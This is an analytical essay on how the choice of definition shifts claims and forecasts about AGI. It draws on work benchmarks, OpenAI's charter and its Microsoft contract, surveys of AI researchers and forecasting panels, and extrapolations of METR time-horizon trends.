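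Suppose a client can hire a professional for $200, the median price in the Remote Labor Index. The client could try an AI agent first, spend $20 worth of time checking the result, and hire the professional only if the agent fails. The table shows the average cost of trying the agent first. Its two prices per attempt are the spending limits that the Center for AI Safety set in mid-2026, $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for other models, so actual costs may be lower.

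| Agent's success rate | $50 per attempt | $150 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | $238 | $338 |
| 41.3% | $187 | $287 |
| 90% | $90 | $190 |

To save money, the agent has to succeed more than 35% of the time at $50 per attempt, and more than 85% of the time at $150. An agent that is as good as a professional on two projects in five would therefore save money only at the lower price.

The example also assumes that the client can recognise bad work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until it agreed with them about the overall success rate of older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while people had given it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. A judge had to open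 the 3D file to notice. As long as AI judges miss such flaws, the cost of using AI includes the time a person spends checking its work.

An average success rate also doesn't show how useful a system is. A 41% rate could mean that an agent always succeeds at 41% of project types, or that it succeeds 41% of the time at every type. In the first case an employer could hand over whole categories of work, but in the second someone would have to check everything. The mid-2026 results suggest that the type of project matters a lot. Success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, even though they finished hours' worth of coding in minutes.

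#### Physical work

The charter doesn't exclude physical work, but tests of AI at work usually do. That choice alone may decide whether a system counts as human-level. If remote cognitive work is only about a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti estimate, a system that did all of it perfectly would still not do most of the economy's valuable work.

Other definitions explicitly exclude physical work. An essay on the Chinese site Huxiu reports that shortly before Astra's release, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be able to do all digital work by the end of 2027, meaning every task that does not involve changing the physical world by hand. His standard is stricter than OpenAI's in requiring all of these tasks, but easier to meet in that it doesn't require robots.

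#### Today's work or tomorrow's

When machines take over a task, people move to other tasks, and the automated task usually becomes cheap. Machines now do most of the farm work that occupied most people in 1800. They might already outperform humans at most of the work that was economically valuable then, though they would not count as highly autonomous.

Under the second reading, the target changes each time AI takes over more tasks. Suppose that AI takes over tasks that account for 60% of today's spending on labour, and their price falls by 95%. If spending on everything else stays the same, the automated tasks will make up only 3 of every 43 dollars spent, or about 7%. AI will then do more than half of the old list of tasks, but only a small share of the valuable work in the new economy.

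Mazeika and colleagues expect AI to differ from earlier machines in this respect. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the jobs they took next. They argue that an AI system that could do all current remote work, and had not merely learned the test, would probably have general skills that let it take over new jobs as they appeared. If they are right, the two readings would give similar dates for a system that could do everything, but could still give very different dates for one that could do only "most" things.

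Deciding which work counts as valuable also involves more than measurement. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, called the charter's wording "a value judgement" in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). What a society pays for depends on its wages, laws and institutions, and she argues that the definition gives too little weight to care and ethical judgement. An evaluator who goes by wages would count a nanny's childcare as "economically valuable work" but not a parent's.

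### How late-2026 systems perform at work

Anthropic's November 2026 table includes four tests of office or freelance work that both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 took:

| Test | Type of work | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 52.0% | 66.1% |
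| OSWorld 2.1 (part) | Operating a computer | 79.5% | 89.3% |

Astra scores at least 50% on two of the tests and Fable 5.2 on three, but the percentages measure different things. The Remote Labor Index score is the share of projects on which AI matched a professional. The AA-Briefcase score is based on a list of requirements, and work that meets half of them may be far below what an employer would accept. The Remote Labor Index is therefore the most relevant to OpenAI's definition, and both models score below 50% on it.

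Even a perfect score on such tests would not show that AI could replace whole jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that the agent receives one clear request with everything it needs, while an employee has to find out what the client wants, ask questions and work within the company's policies. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. Brand and Burnham expect agents with high scores to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

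Some features of the tests put AI at a disadvantage, however. Popular design programs such as Photoshop would not run on the desktop that the Remote Labor Index agents used, so they had to use less capable substitutes. A company that built an AI system for one kind of project could probably get better results. The scores could therefore be too high or too low, but the strongest reason to doubt that late-2026 systems meet OpenAI's definition is how much work the tests leave out.

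### Announcements that AGI has arrived

People have been announcing AGI since well before Astra. Musser recalls that in 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University said it had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Their claim was about generality and did not require the models to do any human job well.

The AI policy writer Dean Ball later said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed at the start of 2026 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She wrote that the model still could not do some useful mental work, such as running a vending machine at a profit, and that AI agents were worse than people at learning on the job. Opus 4.5 completed only about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which supports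 her view. Ball's view would be easier to defend if the work counted were mainly research and writing.

Cotra did not think the argument was worth much effort, because the term was too vague. She proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could maintain themselves and keep making more copies indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz for silicon and build chip factories. She thinks AI might reach this milestone within five years and probably will within ten.

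Cotra's milestone settles most of the questions that the charter leaves open. Physical work counts, the systems must cope with problems that do not exist yet, and nobody has to choose which workers to compare them with. It is less useful for measuring ability alone, because AI could be able to run the whole supply chain while people still ran the power stations. Cotra sees this as an advantage. She expects companies to automate their own production as soon as AI can manage it, and thinks people who doubt this have a real disagreement with her about the future. But a few people might still be doing odd jobs in the supply chain, and nobody would know whether AI could manage without them.

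OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told journalists that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later date the creation of AGI to around this model. He pointed to Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets faster than a person. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as the state of the art in professional work. But TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials gave no score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of the kind of work its definition of AGI mentions.

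Huang made his announcement three days later. According to Huxiu, he noted in the same post that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia hardware and that 400,000 more Nvidia chips were coming. Huang's company sells the chips, so the post was partly an advertisement. His claim may still be true, but his commercial interest is a reason to ask what test supports it.

Gary Marcus replied to Huang with his own test. AGI Society explains that Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had earlier agreed on ten very different tasks, and that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. This standard is more useful than Huang's because it specifies the tasks and how many of them AI must complete. Other people could still reasonably choose different tasks or require all ten.

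Other researchers objected for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Such gaps would count against a claim that AI matches people at everything, but not against the charter's definition, which requires only "most" work. Goertzel told Musser that he could do everything Astra did, but that Astra did it faster. This counts against Astra for someone who defines AGI by its originality, but may count in its favour for an employer who pays by the hour.

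OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on its website, gives a second definition of AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans this meant, and what the systems had to be smarter at. Brockman's claim is easier to defend under this definition, which doesn't mention work. Under the charter's definition, Astra's score of 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index is evidence against the claim.

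### A contract that depended on AGI

Unlike most people who argue about AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI needed to agree on a definition, because for years their business agreement depended on when AGI arrived. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to its technology, excluding AGI. The 2019 contract, which became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, used almost the same definition as OpenAI's charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

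*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites press reports from December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. That threshold is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures commercial success rather than ability.

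In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI that it made. A great deal depended on the verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although the payments would be spread over a longer period.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
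- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products themselves no longer depended on AGI, and would last until 2032 in any case.

A panel still needs a standard to apply, and the announcement named neither the experts nor the test they would use. OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so each company had a reason to dispute any standard the panel chose. The Decoder observed that the companies with the most money at stake were also the ones making the decision. It also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and planned to define what that meant when the time came.

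In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement published by OpenAI that the contractual definition and the procedure had not changed. Two months later they replaced the trigger with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

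The companies said they made the change for simplicity and predictability, though they may have had other reasons. Still, with billions of dollars at stake, they had tried a definition based on work, a profit target and an expert panel, and then chose terms that required none of them. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and might have ended the payments to Microsoft. By September 2026, Brockman, OpenAI's president, could say that AGI had arrived without either consequence. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

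### Why people argue more as AI gets closer

People disagree more about what AGI means now that AI is much better. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near*, explains this by comparing AGI to a holiday in New York. Travellers far away can easily agree to buy plane tickets to New York. As they get closer, they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, then which district, theatre and seats. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has explained the disputes over AGI in a similar way.

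Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the best programs could only read postcodes or filter spam, progress toward one version of AGI was progress toward all of them, so the differences hardly mattered. AI has since improved unevenly, so it has met some definitions but remains far from others. Toner suggests that people name the specific change they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research or AI that can adapt as well as a person.

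The LessWrong post goes further and treats the amount of disagreement as evidence that AGI is near. One commenter mocked this reasoning by pointing out that people also disagree heavily about what the second coming of Christ will look like. People dispute vague ideas whether or not the events they describe are close, so disagreement about what "AGI" means does not show that AGI is about to arrive.

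It is sounder to infer only that AI has passed the easiest definitions and not the hardest, which is what Toner means when she places it inside the cloud. In 2010, AI did not outperform people at most work, whatever share of tasks, group of workers and price an evaluator chose. By 2026, whether it did depended on those choices. That change is good evidence for the narrower inference, but it doesn't show how long AI will take to meet the hardest definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AI had met their definition in 2023, while Cotra's forecast gives better than even odds of a self-sufficient AI population by 2036. Even if all of them are right, more than a decade could separate the two milestones.

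## How survey answers change with the definition

A forecaster with a settled view of AI progress should give later dates for harder definitions of human-level AI and similar dates for equivalent ones. AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers provide a check on the second point, because they include two nearly equivalent questions about when machines will outperform people at everything. In 2023, the answers to the two questions were 69 years apart.

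### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the other about full automation of labor (FAOL):

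- HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- FAOL exists when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation meets this condition if "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

AI Impacts told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. It also told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", so it did not matter whether anyone would use the machines.

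Different researchers answered the two questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random (described in its methods *FAQ*), so the two groups should have held the same views on average. A large difference between their answers must therefore come from the questions.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
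| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) therefore cannot come later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. The researchers' answers had the opposite order at both ends of the range. For example, they gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 but gave FAOL the same chance only by 2037.

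The HLMI definition covers every task, including a surgeon's work of deciding what to do next and taking over when a colleague is ill, so machines that met it could do whole occupations. The reverse does not quite follow, because machines that could do every job might still be worse than people at something nobody does for a living. That exception would make HLMI come later than the automation of every job, so it cannot explain the gap.

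Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. If respondents had answered both questions from the same forecast, news about AI should have moved both dates in the same direction.

### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause, but the two questions differed in more than the definition. AI Impacts asked only the HLMI group to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A researcher who expected a war or a collapse of research funding would have had reason to give a later date for FAOL.

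The assumption that nothing disrupts science may explain some of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but probably not most of it. A straight line between the two published points for FAOL, 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, gives a chance of about 15% by 2047, compared with 50% for HLMI under that assumption. To explain the whole difference, researchers would have to expect a 70% chance of a disruption serious enough to prevent full automation before 2047.

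AI Impacts also had the FAOL group think about particular jobs first. It asked them when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Imagining a machine performing surgery brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

In an earlier version of their 2024 paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues grouped the occupations that AI researchers named as the last to be automated. The largest group was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many of the researchers apparently thought of jobs like their own. Their prediction looks less likely to be right after AI's results in mathematics in 2026.

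The earlier version also suggests two ways the questions may have been misread. Researchers may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, 2047 is a forecast for mental work alone, which is an easier milestone than the one in the definition. Some may also have given the date when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction, which would make 2116 a forecast for a harder milestone than the one defined. In either case, people who quote the date with the official definition are describing an event that many of the researchers did not have in mind.

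AI Impacts derived a third estimate more indirectly, by asking researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it and extending that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This somewhat favours the earlier date. But each projection covers one area of AI, and human-level performance in all of these areas would still not amount to machines that can do every job.

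### Definitions that really differ

Other surveys changed the substance of the definition. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences about the tasks that humans are currently paid to do. The median forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to automate 90% of those tasks in 25 years and 99% of them in 50 years. These answers are consistent, because 99% is a harder standard than 90%, but the doubling in time shows how much a forecast can depend on whether "human level" allows a few exceptions.

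*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by contrast, reports that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently". This definition is looser than HLMI because it allows exceptions, yet the date is only a year earlier than the 2061 from AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different samples, but allowing exceptions hardly changed the date, while replacing "task" with "occupation" changed it by decades.

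The 2019 survey also included a small group who had answered in 2016. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift could easily be chance, but it shows how unsteady such dates are.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of its questions. It gave half of the researchers three probabilities and asked for the year matching each, and it gave the other half three future dates and asked for the probabilities.

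| Form of question | What AI Impacts gave | What researchers supplied | 50% chance of HLMI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10%, 50% and 90% | Number of years | 17 years |
| Fixed years | Usually 10, 20 and 50 years | Probability | 34 years |

Both forms of the question used the same definition, but the form that mentioned "50 years" doubled the expected wait, moving the forecast from about 2040 to about 2057. All three surveys showed an effect in this direction. Perhaps researchers who see "50 years" take it as a hint that sensible forecasts extend that far. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

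This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. The fall is still real, because AI Impacts used the same questions and the same mixture of forms in both years. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' expectations have changed than of which year they expect.

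The date also depends on how AI Impacts combines answers. The group fits a smooth curve to each researcher's three points to estimate that person's probability for every year, and then averages the curves. The 2047 date is the year the average reaches 50%. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, although only one of them has a median of 2047.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of individual answers, with very high confidence that this would be an improvement. With moderate confidence, it also recommends pooling the answers about HLMI and FAOL. With equal weights, the straight-line estimate above would give about a one-in-three chance that machines outperform people at everything by 2047. Pooling makes sense if the two questions roughly measure the same belief, but if researchers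 were thinking of mental work in one case and all work in the other, the pooled figure would not describe their forecast for either.

Who responds to the survey affects the forecasts less than the wording does. Only about 15% of those invited took part, but AI Impacts paid them, kept the invitation vague about the subject and compared participants with people who did not reply. It found that researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI sooner, by 11 years according to the 2024 version of the paper. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date, but the change would have been much smaller than the 69-year gap between the two questions. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

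### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists) and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel. The institute asked the experts and superforecasters about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published their answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

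Its definition is much more specific than the one in OpenAI's charter. The AI system must be commercially available and must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by how people performed in 2025. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation that is not mainly physical. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

| | HLMI (2023 survey) | AGI (2026 panel) |
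|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Included | Excluded |
| Share of tasks | All | At least 90% in each occupation |
| Human standard | "Human workers" | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Cost | Less than human workers | Up to five times human labour |
| Availability | Technically feasible | On the market |
| Experts' 50% date | 2047 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The panel's experts gave a slightly later date than the researchers surveyed in 2023, although one would expect an earlier date. The panel's definition is stricter about the human standard and about availability, but it is easier to meet in every other respect, and excluding physical work should make a big difference by itself. The experts also answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress.

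The experts' median date is later still if it isn't conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive by then and, if it did, a median year of 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional probabilities were 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, and interpolating between them puts the overall median in about 2057. This is approximate, because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

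The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they would agree. It did not ask directly when such a system would exist. Agreement could easily come later than the system, since somebody would have to test it in every non-physical occupation and persuade the sceptics. Agreement could also come before the system exists, if a new model impresses panelists before anyone has tested it. Brockman and Huang both announced AGI in September 2026 without naming a test. A delay seems more likely on a panel with a detailed definition, which would make 2050 a little late as a forecast of the technology.

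A footnote in the institute's summary describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The best person in a field is a much harder standard than the 90th percentile. But the footnote is less strict in other ways, because it sets no limit on cost and "the vast majority" of tasks overall could leave out whole occupations. Respondents who used the footnote could reasonably have given a different year from those who used the main definition.

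The institute had a similar problem with the panel's first results. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario that included AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing new cures for cancer. The question had asked what panelists would say about the scenarios, not how likely each one was, and the institute later reworded the result. A critic made this objection at length in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The critic also cites the institute's 2023 survey on existential risk, in which a change of wording changed the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000.

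### Who answers

Different groups can also give very different dates for the same definition. Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the year's progress in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior and, on the whole, worried about AI. Using AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, half expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed had given 2047 for the same definition.

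These forecasters chose to take part, many after seeing the survey on social media or in AI Digest's newsletter, so they do not represent AI researchers in general. Other people who follow AI closely expect some milestones even sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, but that milestone covers only one occupation.

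### How forecasts of 2025 and 2026 turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047, but the AI Digest forecasters also made predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
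| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Respondents predicted most of the benchmark scores closely and overestimated one. Their largest errors were outside the benchmarks, where they predicted half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern.

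Most other forecasters did worse, nearly always because they expected too little progress. Todd (2026) reviewed their record in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that the advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

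Todd, a member of the institute's panel, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The score was 94% by September 2026. He says he erred partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He says he also misjudged what a small rise in a low score means. If scores double at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a two-point gain can signal much larger gains to come.

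The spring 2026 panel made a similar error. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon of any AI model on software tasks, at 80% reliability, was about 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that the experts expected by December had already happened.

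The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050, three years after the forecast date for HLMI. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median estimate was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, and less than two years after that survey, Alpöge released a proof of it that he had found with Claude.

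Most forecasters seem to have thought such an early date very unlikely, though a single surprise cannot show that their forecasts were bad as a whole. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The institute's panel was closer. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Because that wording includes substantial help, it matters less how much of the Riemann proof was Alpöge's work.

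The researchers surveyed in 2023 were wrong about both the dates and the order of events. They expected machines to outperform people at every ordinary task slightly before solving the most famous problems in mathematics. But machines solved such problems first, while the best model still fell short of a professional on most freelance projects. A forecaster therefore cannot correct the survey's dates by shifting them all by the same number of years.

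Such a correction would have been wrong in the past. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them. Researchers in 2022 and 2023 therefore thought the earlier forecasts for particular tasks had mostly been too optimistic. Since 2025, forecasts have been too pessimistic, but the errors are concentrated in mathematics, programming and company revenue. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This record is a good reason to bring forward dates for AI that reasons as well as an expert, but a weaker reason to do so for machines that could do every job.

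Epoch AI divided the AI Digest forecasters into those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so the comparison doesn't show which group's HLMI date to believe. Some people with late dates for HLMI expect test scores to rise as quickly as others expect, but they think a high score is weaker evidence of how soon a machine could take over the work.

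## How the chosen milestone changes forecasts based on trends

A forecaster can also extend a measured trend to see when it reaches a chosen milestone. The most commonly used trend is METR's time horizon. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve for each model showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve falls to 80%, so it reflects how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works.

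In May 2026, as the expert panel was finishing its survey, the longest 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches H hours is

months = doubling time × log₂(H / 3.1)

The table applies this to three possible lines. Its last column shows the result if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

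| Line to cross | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling time shrinks from 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | 5 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| A working month (167 hours) | 23 months | 40 months | 18 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 37 months | 65 months | 25 months |

Suppose two forecasters agree on every measurement and both expect the length of tasks AI can complete to keep doubling every four months. One thinks AI matches a programmer when it can do a day's work, and the other thinks it must be able to do a year's work. The first forecasts October 2026, and the second forecasts June 2029, 32 months later.

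The doubling time has little effect on when a near milestone is reached, but a large effect for a distant one. Lengthening it from four months to seven delays the working-day horizon by four months and the working-year horizon by 28 months, to October 2031. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, as in the last column, the milestones move closer together. Only 20 months then separate the working day from the working year, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The choice of milestone therefore matters less for forecasters who expect progress to accelerate.

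Forecasters also have to choose a success rate. If a model's 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon, a forecaster who accepts 50% will expect AI to reach each milestone two doublings sooner than one who requires 80%. At the faster rate of one doubling every four months, that is eight months.

### Which part of the trend to extend

Both steady rates in the table are close to METR's figures. Its original 2025 study found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, gives almost the same figure for the whole period, but the doubling time is much shorter if the trend starts later.

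| Start of the trend | Doubling time | 80% horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | May 2031 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2029 |
| 2024 | 89 days | August 2028 |

METR calculated these doubling times for the 50% horizon, so the dates assume that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate. Changing the starting year moves the date by 33 months, about as much as changing the milestone from a day's work to a year's work.

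Some evidence supports basing forecasts on recent years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves predicted later results on four measures of progress. On three of them, a pair of straight lines fit best, with models that reason before answering improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. But those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, where models have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

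The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

The length of METR's time horizons is less certain than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would shift every forecast date by about five months, much less than the choice of starting year does.

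METR has little human data for its longest tasks. It timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are more than 14 months of progress apart. Milestones set at a month or a year of work are well beyond what METR's original tasks could test.

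Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a tenfold increase. Some of the horizon's rapid early growth may have come from passing through this range, where difficulty barely rose. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with human time roughly as METR assumed, which gives some support to trend lines for longer horizons within the range of the data.

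### Tests and ordinary work

A year-long horizon on METR's tasks might correspond to a much shorter one in an office. In its original study, METR scored tasks for "messiness", based on factors such as whether mistakes were irreversible or success was hard to measure. Messiness hindered AI more than people, but AI improved at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks. If that pattern holds, AI's performance on ordinary work will follow the same trend with a delay.

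Estimates of the delay differ widely. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon at about 20 times METR's figure. For typical tasks inside AI companies, it puts the horizon at a half to a third of METR's figure. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds a much larger gap. It compares data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI with the METR horizons implied by the same models' scores on Epoch's capability index.

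| Type of work | Horizon compared with METR-style tests | Effect on dates at a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Easily checked software tasks (Redwood Research) | About 20 times longer | 17 months earlier |
| Typical tasks at AI companies (Redwood Research) | 2 to 3 times shorter | 4 to 6 months later |
| Research tasks inside OpenAI (Naam) | 33 times shorter | 20 months later |
| Research tasks inside Google (Naam) | 41 times shorter | 21 months later |

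Naam's figures are for 80% success and Redwood Research's are for 50%, which may explain part of the difference between them. Some of Naam's gap may also come from his benchmark estimates. He puts the longest 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work. Extending the 3.1-hour result from May at a four-month doubling gives only about six hours, which is still 30 times OpenAI's figure.

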